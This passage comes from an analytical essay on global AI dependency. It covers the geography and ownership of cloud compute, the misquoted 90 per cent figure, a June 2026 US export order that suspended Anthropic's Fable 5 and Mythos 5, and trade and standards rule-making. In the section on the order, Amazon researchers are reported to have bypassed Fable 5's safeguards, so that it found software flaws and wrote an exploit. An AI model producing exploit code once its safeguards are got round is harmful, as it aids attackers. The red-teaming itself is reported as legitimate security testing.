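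Applications are the easiest stage to enter. A Kenyan company can build a service for clinics on another company's model, but it pays the model's developer, who pays the cloud provider, who has probably paid Nvidia. The Kenyan company can keep a good profit if it knows its customers better than its suppliers do, at least until one of them offers a similar service.

Wallerstein's theory fits this chain better than Frank's. Taiwan was a Japanese colony until 1945 and then relied heavily on American aid and American buyers, yet it became the main manufacturer of advanced chips without cutting those ties. Wallerstein would also expect profits to stay where few companies compete, which is currently truer of chips and cloud computing than of AI models.

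### Counting cloud regions

Governments need to know where AI computing hardware is located, partly because a state can most easily enforce its rules on its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the world's public cloud compute for AI, meaning compute that anyone can rent.

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues used the websites and customer menus of six large cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, to record where they offered five types of Nvidia chip. Customers have to choose a cloud region, which is a cluster of linked data centres near a named city, and the menu lists the chips available there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had such chips. China had 27 of these 101 regions and the United States had 22,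 but of the nine regions with the H100, then the best chip, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

They then sorted countries by the best chip available:

- The "Compute North" had A100 or H100 chips, which are suitable for training models. Besides the United States and China it contained 15 countries and territories, of which Lehdonvirta and colleagues regarded only India as part of the Global South.
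- The "Compute South" had only the older V100, which is adequate for running a finished model. It contained 13 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa.
- The "Compute Desert" had no public cloud compute for AI and contained every other country, including nearly all of the poorest.

Taiwan was in the Compute South, although it makes most of the world's advanced chips. Finland was in the Compute Desert because its cloud region had none of the chips on the list, although the government-backed LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani had 11,912 AI chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The categories are therefore better used as a guide to one kind of compute than as a ranking of national power.

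The method also leaves out Google's own chips, private clusters such as Meta's, and the number of chips in each region, which providers keep secret. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* adopts the method and acknowledges that it shows only whether a chip is available. The ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought American regions probably had more of each chip than regions elsewhere. If so, the count understates the gap.

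New chips may be concentrated in the United States simply because they reach American regions first, in which case other countries should catch up. But the early concentration of AI companies there may also have sustained itself, because developers elsewhere can train models in American data centres with little loss of speed. In that case, the gap could persist. Distance does cause delays when running a model for users, which helps explain why older chips have spread more widely. A dependency theorist would find the second explanation more familiar, but neither requires anyone to have planned the result.

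In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examined how much AI compute is on each country's territory and which countries' companies own the data centres and supply the chips. They added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, of which 132 in 33 countries had AI chips. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had chips suitable only for running them.

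In South America only Brazil hosted any such compute, and in Africa only South Africa did. The 2023 count had also included Argentina, Chile and Peru, which each had one region with the V100. These three countries probably dropped out because the V100, launched in 2017, had become too old to matter, and not because they lost any machines.

Ownership matters more than location. American companies ran 63 AI hubs outside the United States and Chinese companies ran 19 outside China, according to a 2025 New York Times article by Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur that the NZ Herald reprinted. All but three of the Chinese companies' foreign hubs used Nvidia chips, so a country may host a Chinese-owned data centre that runs on American technology. A 2018 American law also lets investigators demand data from American providers wherever it is stored, so building a data centre at home does not remove foreign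 jurisdiction. Only the United States, China and a few European countries qualified as sovereign under a strict test requiring both domestic location and domestic ownership, although the researchers acknowledge that they missed smaller local providers.

More recent figures point to some spread of ordinary cloud services. Six large providers opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, including some in Chile, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, bringing their total to 238 (S&P Global, 2026). However, this count does not separate regions with AI chips from those without. Middle-income countries other than China and India have 48 per cent of the world's people, but in June 2025 they hosted 3 per cent of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers and 1 per cent of the total capacity of those 500 machines, according to the World Bank.

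### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Officials and consultants often say that the United States and China control more than 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The figure seems to come from Satariano and Mozur's article, which said only that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, citing the Oxford data and other research. In the Oxford data, American companies ran 87 of the 132 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, so the American and Chinese share was 95 per cent. But the researchers had chosen nine providers, six of them American or Chinese, which limited the share that companies from elsewhere could have. They also counted hubs rather than measuring capacity.

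ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeated the claim accurately. Deloitte changed it to 90 per cent of "all AI compute". Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper, that the United States and China control more than 90 per cent of global AI data-centre capacity. Later in the paper, they gave figures of 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China, which come from a different study.

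That study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), estimated how the performance of known AI supercomputers was distributed geographically in March 2025. It warns that location does not necessarily determine ownership or access. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN's Scientific Panel used the same proportions in its July 2026 report. The Next Web wrote that the United States "controls" about three-quarters of the computing power. Two different measurements happened to produce a figure of about 90 per cent, and writers have treated them as one.

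Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owns the chips, which is a better measure of control. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rented abroad.

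| What the researchers measured | Date | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hubs of nine cloud providers, by location | End of 2024 | 20% | 17% | ITPro |
| The same hubs, by nationality of the operator | End of 2024 | 66% | 30% | NZ Herald |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| Computing power of leading AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |

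The five American companies and the Chinese ones together account for a little over 75 per cent. The rest belongs to smaller American firms and everybody else, so the two countries' combined share could be above or below 90 per cent. The familiar claim is most misleading in treating the United States and China as equals, because in ownership of chips China is closer to the rest of the world than to the United States.

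### Intellectual monopoly

Cecilia Rikap developed her theory of intellectual monopoly in *Capitalism, Power and Innovation* (2021) to explain why profits gather in a few companies. An intellectual monopolist controls knowledge that many others helped to produce, whereas an ordinary monopolist is the only seller of a product.

A large company divides research among universities, start-ups, suppliers and open-source programmers. Each works on one part, and only the company has the data, machines and overview to combine the parts. It keeps control of the result through patents, secrecy or exclusive access to data, and collects a rent, which is income that comes more from controlling an asset than from new work. The rent pays for the next round of research. Customers add to the company's advantage by supplying it with more data when they use its services.

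*Who rules the AI age?* (2025), a talk Rikap gave at Oxford, extended the argument to large companies in other industries. Toyota, Siemens, Pfizer and Nestlé use data and AI on big technology companies' clouds for research, marketing and supply chain planning. States are becoming similarly dependent as they move their work to these clouds, and she thinks only the American and Chinese governments deal with the technology companies on more equal terms.

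Companies in rich and poor countries alike can therefore be on the weak side. Toyota is in the same position as a Kenyan start-up, though it can bargain harder. This view explains European anxiety about AI better than Prebisch's theory does, but it weakens the claim that colonial history produced the dependence.

A UN trade report supports the premise of concentration. It found that 100 companies, mostly American and Chinese, accounted for 40 per cent of the world's private investment in research and development (UN Geneva, 2025). Satariano and Mozur described this as 40 per cent of investment in AI, but the figure covers all research and development. Large research budgets also do not prove monopoly, because competing companies spend heavily too.

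The jump from 9 to 47 language-model developers is harder for Rikap to explain. She can reply that many of the newcomers rent computing power from the same few cloud providers, as DeepSeek's presence on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds suggests. Her theory would be hard to defend if cloud profits fell as more developers entered the market.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tested how much foreign users depended on an American model, though that was not its purpose. The model was Anthropic's Fable 5, which shared its underlying system with Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a small group of trusted partners used Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the company's earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) give the sequence:

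- On 9 June, Anthropic released both models.
- On 12 June, at 5:21 in the afternoon in Washington, it received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.
- On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again.
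- On 30 June, it lifted the controls.
- On 1 July, Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 worldwide.

The controls lasted 18 days, and most users lost access to Fable 5 for about 19. Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

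Substitutes existed for most purposes, since Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. Anthropic tested several of them on the task from Amazon's report and found that its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, and equal performance on one task does not make the models equal in general. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few customers can have built much on it.

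Mythos 5 was harder to replace. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so losing access would leave foreign defenders with weaker tools. Rieger (2026) reports in *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* that Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only that month. OpenAI was not a reliable alternative at the frontier either, because it limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request.

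For dependency theory, how the order ended matters more than how long it lasted. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. None of these conditions gave foreign users or their governments a say. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also said that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, though AI researchers usually use the word in a different sense.

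The case strongly supports the claim that one government's decision can remove a tool from users everywhere, but not the claim that the harm falls mainly on poorer countries. Canadians and Europeans lost access along with Kenyans, and so did Americans until officials began exempting some American organisations. Some European lawmakers called the power to shut off access a "kill switch". Aidan Gomez, a founder of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells an alternative, called the order a "massive wake-up call".

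Officials took a flagship Anthropic product off the market in a few hours, and the company had to negotiate for its return. This also counts against Rikap's view that the government is the weaker partner in its alliance with the technology companies.

### Falling prices

AI prices have moved in the opposite direction from those of Prebisch's manufactured goods. The OECD evidence in *Artificial Intelligence markets recent developments and competition issues* shows that the "AI Economic Frontier", the best performance a buyer can get at each price, has moved steadily towards better models at lower prices. A ministry can therefore get the same performance for less than before, or better performance for the same price.

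Prebisch expected producers in rich countries to keep the gains from higher productivity. In AI, they have passed at least some of those gains on to buyers, including buyers in poor countries. For a clinic that needs a fixed level of performance, such as reliable triage, getting the best models a year or two late may not matter much.

A country's terms of trade also depend on what it sells. If cheaper models push down the price of call-centre work or data labelling, the Philippines or Kenya could lose more on exports than it saves on imports. Nobody has yet calculated this balance for a whole country. A company that competes with foreign rivals also needs a model close to the best available, because last year's performance at a much lower price will not help it much if its rivals are using better models.

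Falling prices benefit users by making dependence cheaper and substitution easier, but they do not give users control or independence. The order would have had the same effect even if Fable 5 had been free in June.

### Open-weight models

Users can run open-weight models on their own machines. The best ones come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading American models. If a hospital in Nairobi had been running a downloaded model in June, the order would not have affected it, and no later decision in Washington or Beijing could delete its copy.

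The hospital would still need chips, electricity and people who can maintain the system. If it rented the chips from an American cloud provider, it would depend on that provider instead of a model developer for day-to-day operation. It would keep control of the copy of the model it had downloaded, but would rely on the Chinese developer to publish the next version. The developer chose the training data and can stop publishing new models at any time, and the Chinese government might have its own reasons to encourage or prevent new releases.

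This is still a larger gain than a lower price, because it gives governments a fallback they can test in advance and a better bargaining position with American suppliers. The fallback is weakest in cybersecurity, where a few months can decide whether attackers or defenders find a flaw first.

### Data centres in the Gulf, India and Africa

Governments are also building AI infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, counted more announcements of national projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The investment it tracks is very uneven, with the Middle East and East Asia accounting for more than 80 per cent.

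The Gulf states have money, land and energy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates and the United States as the most competitive places for data centres, and finds that how quickly a data centre can connect to electricity matters more than the electricity's price. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime.

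The Emirates had to accept conditions to obtain American chips. An Emirati company promised the Biden administration that it would keep out Chinese technology, and Song and colleagues report that the country's AI partnership with the United States includes export controls and limits on collaboration with China. When the two governments announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, Lutnick said that American companies would operate it. This resembles the dependent growth that Cardoso and Faletto described. But Abu Dhabi's investment funds have bought shares in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, so some of the profit returns to the Gulf, which rarely happened with Latin America's mining enclaves.

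Africa has less capital and often lacks reliable electricity. Qhala, a Kenyan start-up building a language model for African languages, rents computers outside the continent, and its staff concentrate their work in the morning, when American programmers are asleep and data moves faster. Cassava, a company founded by a Zimbabwean billionaire, planned five data centres in Africa for $500 million and expected them to meet only 10 to 20 per cent of the region's demand. Its chips come from Nvidia, and Google is one of its investors. A proposed UN fund for AI capacity could pay for more computers, but it could not change which companies make them.

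Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI have responded to the demand for independence by offering governments "sovereignty" products. Stanford HAI surveyed these products and found that they can increase domestic control of data and machines but often only rearrange the dependence. Song and colleagues warn that they can "simulate autonomy while deepening dependency". They recommend that countries accept that they cannot be self-sufficient and try to become indispensable somewhere in the supply chain. Brookings calls a similar strategy "managed interdependence" and recommends that governments map their dependencies and diversify suppliers. Becoming indispensable is sensible advice for the Netherlands, which has ASML, but less useful to a country with nothing that others cannot buy elsewhere. A major donor to the Blair Institute is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells cloud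 services to governments.

India has more options than most countries. By late 2025 its government offered local companies and researchers access to about 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour, and it was funding models in Indian languages. India also has a large home market and many engineers, the conditions under which Prebisch thought new industries could grow. Yet most of the chips are Nvidia's, and a ban on further sales would prevent India from replacing them as they became obsolete. The chips it already owns would keep working for several years while it looked for another supplier, whereas Anthropic had to cut off Fable 5 on the day the order arrived.

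## Exclusion from making the rules

A government that rents its computing power from foreign companies can still try to influence the rules for AI. Critics call a state a rule-taker if it has to adapt to rules it had little part in writing. The count of 118 countries outside seven AI initiatives measures only the simplest form of exclusion, having no seat. A country may have a seat but lack the money, staff or visas to use it. Its delegates may speak without changing the text. Rules that others wrote may also reach it through markets, technical standards or trade agreements, regardless of who attended the meetings.

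### Countries without a seat

The host of an AI summit decides who attends. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, credited Britain with bringing Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda and Turkey to Bletchley. They found the Global South much less visible among the other participants, who came mostly from companies and from European and American research institutions, many of them funded by big technology firms.

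Southern hosts can also restrict who attends. Rwanda's 2025 summit was by invitation only, and the University of Sheffield's *Pioneering new approaches to AI through participation* reports a complaint that the organisers mainly wanted companies and regulators to attend. This preference may have kept out researchers, civil society and the people who use AI systems.

A country can also lose a seat it already had. South Africa was a founding member of the G20, which adopted AI principles in 2019. The United States has left it off the list for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reported that South Africa's ambassador in Washington said his government had moved on and was already talking to Britain, the next host.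 The dispute was not about AI, but South Africa will miss any discussion of AI among the leaders in Miami.

### Seats without staff, money or visas

Technical standards are agreed ways to design, test or manage a product. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 170 national standards bodies as members. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards jointly run JTC 1, a committee on information technology whose subcommittee SC 42 writes standards for AI. National bodies can join JTC 1 as participating members, which vote, or as observers.

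ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 participating members for its May 2026 meeting in São Paulo. Nigeria and South Africa were the only African members, and Brazil was the only Latin American one. A year earlier, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) listed 29 for a meeting in Singapore, including Ecuador, Indonesia and Zimbabwe, with Ethiopia, Libya and Rwanda among the observers. The lists changed so much in a year that they probably show who took part in each meeting, not who was entitled to.

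China has used its seat far more effectively. It sent 29 experts to the committee's November 2025 meeting in Chengdu, which had a little over 100 delegates, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The delegation secured a new group on neuromorphic computing, which uses hardware modelled on the brain, led by a Chinese expert. Holding the meeting in China made it cheap to send a large delegation, but a delegation of that size can also follow several working groups at once, which is impossible for a single official from Lagos.

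Visas are another obstacle. Hall and Ray note that people from outside government learned of their places at Bletchley a month or less beforehand, when British visas took three weeks on average. Fortune (2019) reported that delayed or refused visas kept more than half of the African invitees from a 2018 Montreal workshop for Black AI researchers. Moving a meeting to the South does not always help. Visa problems kept more than 300 people from a digital rights conference in Costa Rica, according to Context. Government officials are also refused visas. Uganda usually sends 30 to 50 officials to the UN General Assembly, but *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (Bociurkiw, 2026) reported that American visa refusals cut its delegation to five in September 2026. Many governments asked for a larger role in AI rules at that session.

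The terms of reference for the UN's Global Dialogue encourage states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions to help participants from developing countries travel, according to CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue*. Global Network Initiative's *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?* describes a project that helped an activist from Nepal attend the Dialogue. Such support allows more people to take part, but donors choose who receives it.

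### Speaking without changing the text

It is hard to prove that a delegate was ignored, because organisers seldom publish the drafts and amendments that would show it. The Global Dialogue offers some indirect evidence. Safety was the first choice of most non-government groups in their written submissions, but the co-chairs' summary had no heading for it. However, the co-chairs were summarising the meeting, not the submissions, so their summary may be accurate.

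Africans also joined the working groups that prepared the 2026 Delhi summit, but Nalwoga (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit*, found a "stark representation gap" at the summit itself. Finding out whether the working groups influenced the declaration would require comparing their proposals with the final text.

Organisers can also interfere with what an invited speaker says. Abeba Birhane, who led the study of regulatory capture, gave a keynote at the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. In *AI for good, with caveats*, Goudarzi (2025) reports that the organisers approached her about the speech only hours before she was due on stage, and describes the result as censorship. Because this was a speech rather than a negotiation, it is evidence more about what people are allowed to say at such events than about who writes the rules.

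### The reach of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is, and to some foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use in Europe. Suppose a Kenyan firm sells a German employer software that ranks job applicants. The Act treats such software as high-risk, so the firm has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and appoint a representative in the EU. If maintaining a separate version for Kenya costs more than selling one version everywhere, Kenyan applicants will get the European version too. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of European rules through the market the Brussels effect.

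The clearest cases of foreign firms adapting are American. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which offers a way to show compliance with the Act, while Meta refused. So firms from rich countries also take rules from Brussels, but they can afford lobbyists there, which a start-up in Nairobi cannot. There is much less evidence about how southern firms have responded, and a firm with no European customers may not need to respond.

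### Trade clauses on source code

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025) explains that a regulator may need it to check a product, such as a medical device, before it goes on sale, or to investigate harm or discrimination afterwards. Many trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code as a condition of market access. Companies fear that governments will pass their secrets to local competitors. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (Blavatnik School of Government, 2024) warns that these bans hinder audits of AI systems.

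The Trump administration has concluded trade agreements containing these clauses with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), published by CCIA, an association of American technology companies, compares the texts. All ten agreements let authorities obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case. Malaysia also kept the right to require access to software in critical infrastructure. In exchange for the American terms, Malaysia agreed, among other things, to stop requiring American cloud providers and social media platforms to pay 6 per cent of their local revenue into a domestic fund.

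The promises on source code are one-sided. Argentina promises not to demand code from Americans, but the clause contains no matching American promise. If Bangladesh breaks its agreement and consultations fail, the United States may bring back its tariffs. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures.

Critics in Indonesia say the US-Indonesia trade deal leaves the country less room to regulate data and digital platforms, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). The US Supreme Court has since ruled parts of the tariff programme unlawful. *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026), an opinion piece in the same newspaper, predicts that the technology clauses will last even if the tariff provisions do not. Indonesia could then be left with concessions it made under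 a tariff threat that no longer exists.

Europe asks for similar terms. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) examines a clause that stops India from requiring source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software. India can still obtain code during investigations, inspections and enforcement, but Kushe thinks it has no clear power to test high-risk systems before launch or to audit them routinely. Meanwhile, Article 74 of the AI Act lets European authorities examine such systems at home. India got better terms from Britain. Their agreement expressly mentions "algorithmic accountability" and does not protect descriptions of an algorithm in other documents.

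The contrast with Article 74 is smaller than it looks. Article 74 lets European authorities get source code only on a reasoned request, after documents and other tests have proved insufficient. India might be able to write a similar law under its existing exceptions. But Mahusin and Prilliadi note that the EU's agreement with Singapore expressly allows access before and after a product goes on sale. India could reasonably ask for the same wording when the parties to its own agreement review it after five years.

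### The TWAIL argument

Scholars in the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) school have a general explanation for such outcomes. Antony Anghie, one of its best-known members, argues that European lawyers developed the idea of sovereignty partly through colonial rule. In the nineteenth century, these lawyers held that "uncivilised" peoples lacked full sovereignty, yet accepted their signatures as valid on treaties that gave away their land.

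Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, apply this approach to AI. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh teaches technology law in Toronto, and Miracle Okumu Mudeyi was training as an advocate in Kenya. Their argument has three steps:

1. International law carries forward hierarchies that formed under empire.
2. AI governance rests on that law, including treaties on investment, trade and intellectual property.
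3. Countries start from unequal positions, so rules that sound neutral affect them unequally.

They conclude that AI governance will preserve the old hierarchy unless southern states change it. They illustrate false neutrality with facial recognition, which makes more mistakes on people with darker skin. A law that permits it everywhere on the same terms exposes some populations to many more errors than others.

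The historical part of the argument is well supported, but the link to AI is less so. Effoduh and Mudeyi say that rule-makers in Brussels, Washington and Beijing drafted instruments such as the OECD principles and the AI Act, although China belongs to neither the OECD nor the EU. They also say that investment treaties prevent countries from passing measures such as data protection laws. But they discuss Nigeria's data protection rules, and Kenya used its own data protection law against Worldcoin. It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that foreign investors can threaten a government with expensive arbitration when it proposes a new rule.

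The source-code clauses support the TWAIL scholars' argument better than most of their own examples. The American agreements openly bind one side, while the agreement between India and Britain sounds neutral because neither country may demand code from the other's companies. The Indian law firm JSA expects Indian AI start-ups to gain from this protection (*India-UK CETA*, 2025). A country that buys nearly all its software abroad would give up the same power and get very little back. That supports the point about unequal effects, but the difference between India and such a country lies in their software industries, which a TWAIL scholar would still have to connect to colonial history.

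Effoduh and Mudeyi want international law to recognise data sovereignty, meaning southern countries' control over their data and the income from it. They also want southern countries to develop AI together, lawyers to challenge the idea that technology is neutral, and a UN treaty to guarantee fair representation in standards bodies. They distrust international law, but it can still help weak states, which usually have more use for rules than strong states do. Newly independent states, for example, used it to claim their natural resources.

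### Png on inclusion

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, doubts that more seats in rule-making would be enough. She contrasts "inclusive AI governance", which bodies such as the OECD, UNESCO and the World Economic Forum promote, with the demands of critical scholars and activists in the South. These bodies want a wider range of people to help write ethical guidelines. The southern critics also want to change who owns cables and data centres, how companies treat the workers who label data, and where companies try out unfinished products. They also object to regulatory monopoly, in which a few rich countries and China write the standards and intellectual property rules that everyone else has to use.

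A forum can therefore become more diverse while the conditions that its new members complain about stay the same. Png calls this the "paradox of participation", a term from research on development projects. In Cox's terms it would be co-optation. Png, however, sees inclusion as a necessary first step and proposes three roles that southern governments, researchers, companies and civil society should help to define:

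- They can challenge institutions that exclude them. When Kenya's government introduced its digital identity system, for example, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission took it to court.
- They can act as experts on harm. South Africa's digital identity card reminds some citizens of the population register that the apartheid government used to classify people by race, which an official in Geneva might not think of.
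- They can offer other ways to govern, such as sharing decisions with affected communities, negotiating through the Group of 77 or building technology under local control.

The Kenyan case also shows that a government and its citizens can want opposite things, as Png acknowledges. Giving Kenya's government a seat would not have given the Nubian Rights Forum one. Png adds that international AI initiatives often expect civil society groups to contribute without pay. Her three roles would require more of this work, so they depend on somebody funding it.

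### Arguments from distributive justice

Other scholars start from distributive justice, the fair division of benefits and burdens. In *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024) propose four tests for AI governance: who receives the benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own. Only the third concerns rule-making. A country could receive cheap, useful AI without a voice in standards, and having a voice would not guarantee that it did.

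Effoduh and colleagues argue that richer states have a duty to close the gap, and that doing so is not just charity. They rely partly on the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members. Rawls refused to apply that principle between countries and accepted only a limited duty to assist, so they need an argument for going further than he did. Their legal basis is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which calls for international cooperation and recognises a right to share in scientific progress. China has ratified the covenant. The United States, whose companies own most of the computing power, signed it in 1977 but never ratified it and so is not bound by it.

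Applying the tests also requires figures that hardly anyone has. South Centre (2026) has asked the UN's Scientific Panel to work out who gains and who pays when companies build AI infrastructure, and how much value leaves developing countries as data.

### Voluntary rules and free choices

Most international AI rules are voluntary, but trade law gives international standards more force. Governments can ignore a summit declaration, and ISO calls its standards voluntary in *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). However, the World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) explains that World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements encourage members to adopt international standards and withdraw national ones that conflict with them, with exceptions for reasons such as security, health and the environment. A government that writes its own test for AI products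 may therefore have to justify departing from the international standard. The source-code clauses will be binding once the agreements that contain them take effect.

States can also pass their own laws. Mahusin and Prilliadi found that Indonesia requires suppliers of custom software for public bodies to hand over the code or deposit it with a third party. At least five of the ten American agreements, including Indonesia's, exempt government purchases from the source-code clause, so a ministry that buys an AI system can still insist on seeing the code. A state's freedom to refuse a clause altogether depends more on its bargaining power. The United States withdrew its source-code proposal from WTO negotiations in 2023, then obtained such clauses from ten partners one at a time while threatening tariffs. India, with its huge market, was in a stronger position when it accepted Britain's clause.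 Jain's *India-UK trade deal sets new benchmark* describes that agreement as a marked change in India's trade policy, which had avoided firm digital commitments.

Copying a foreign law can save drafting time and help exporters who already follow it. Ahmed, in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*, criticises a "copy and paste" approach to Western standards, which she thinks ignores local needs and can increase dependence on foreign experts. But Kenya's Data Protection Act, which borrows heavily from European law, worked against Worldcoin because a local organisation could bring the case and a local court could decide it. A country that copied the AI Act but lacked people who could inspect AI systems would get much less from it.

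The objection about speed is stronger. Png herself quotes researchers who warn that inclusive governance makes consensus harder to reach. If governments needed to agree within weeks on how to warn each other about a dangerous model, it would make sense for the few countries with such models to sign first and for others to join later. That reasoning doesn't apply to standards committees, which usually take years over a text. And the United States and China, which already have seats in nearly every forum, have most often held up frontier agreements by refusing to sign or staying away.

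### What a seat would change

Inviting excluded countries does not ensure that they can attend, because their delegates may still be unable to pay for flights or get visas. Funding would probably achieve most in the standards committees, where participating countries such as Zimbabwe and Germany already have one vote each. Five more African countries with trained staff could influence decisions there sooner than at a summit where the host controls the draft.

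Who represents a country or region also matters. Ahmed argues that members of a privileged minority in South Africa, supported by foreign donors, present themselves abroad as the voice of Africans. She gives no figures, but her point applies to any delegation. Publishing who proposed each change to a draft would at least let people at home see what their representatives asked for.

Kenya cannot hold a seat in the European Parliament, so it can influence the AI Act only from outside, by commenting on drafts or bargaining over market access. Two countries negotiating a trade deal are equally represented, even if one is weaker, yet Bangladesh accepted terms that let the United States restore tariffs. Its negotiators needed other buyers for the country's exports, or allies who would refuse the same clause. Southeast Asian governments have been negotiating a common digital agreement, and Mahusin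 and Prilliadi recommend that it protect regulators' access to source code before and after a product goes on sale. Meanwhile, Cambodia, Indonesia and Malaysia have each agreed separate terms with the United States.

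## Who sits on international expert bodies

Many governments rely on experts to tell them what AI can do and which harms are backed by good evidence before they agree on rules. Few ministries could check this for themselves. Critics therefore ask where the experts come from, much as they ask who attends a summit. Experts are there to report evidence rather than speak for a country, but where they live and work can affect which studies they choose to read and which subjects they think deserve a chapter.

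### Three kinds of representation

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished standing for people from acting for them. A body has descriptive representation if its members resemble the people concerned, for example by coming from the same places. It has substantive representation if those people's concerns shape its findings. Critical scholars add epistemic representation, where a body accepts other ways of knowing, such as practical experience or indigenous knowledge, alongside published research.

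A UN panel reviewing AI translation in hospitals would improve its descriptive representation by appointing an Ethiopian computer scientist. It would improve its substantive representation by examining mistakes in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, whoever suggested the subject. Accepting nurses' records of dangerous mistranslations as evidence before any journal had published them would be epistemic representation.

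The political scientist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that descriptive representation matters most when a group has reason to distrust outsiders, or when its political interests are not yet clearly defined. Both conditions are common in AI governance. A government that has never regulated an AI system may not know what to ask an expert panel to investigate, so it helps if some members would notice the relevant problems without being asked.

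In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the British philosopher Miranda Fricker describes two ways people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make sense of their experience, or explain it to others, because people like them had little part in forming shared concepts. Fricker's example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor's molestation. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Wood could give only personal reasons for leaving, and the authorities refused her unemployment benefit.

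The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that safeguards against misuse may not fit local conditions. A scam in East Africa, for instance, might use mobile money and a local language, and if the people who design safety tests have no category for such fraud, they may never count it. Fricker's theory does not cover every omission, however. Experts may leave out a subject without any prejudice, because their mandate excludes it or because they run out of time.

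### How three bodies chose their members

| Body | Members | Who chose them | Their task |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023–2024 | 39 | The UN Secretary-General | Write policy recommendations |
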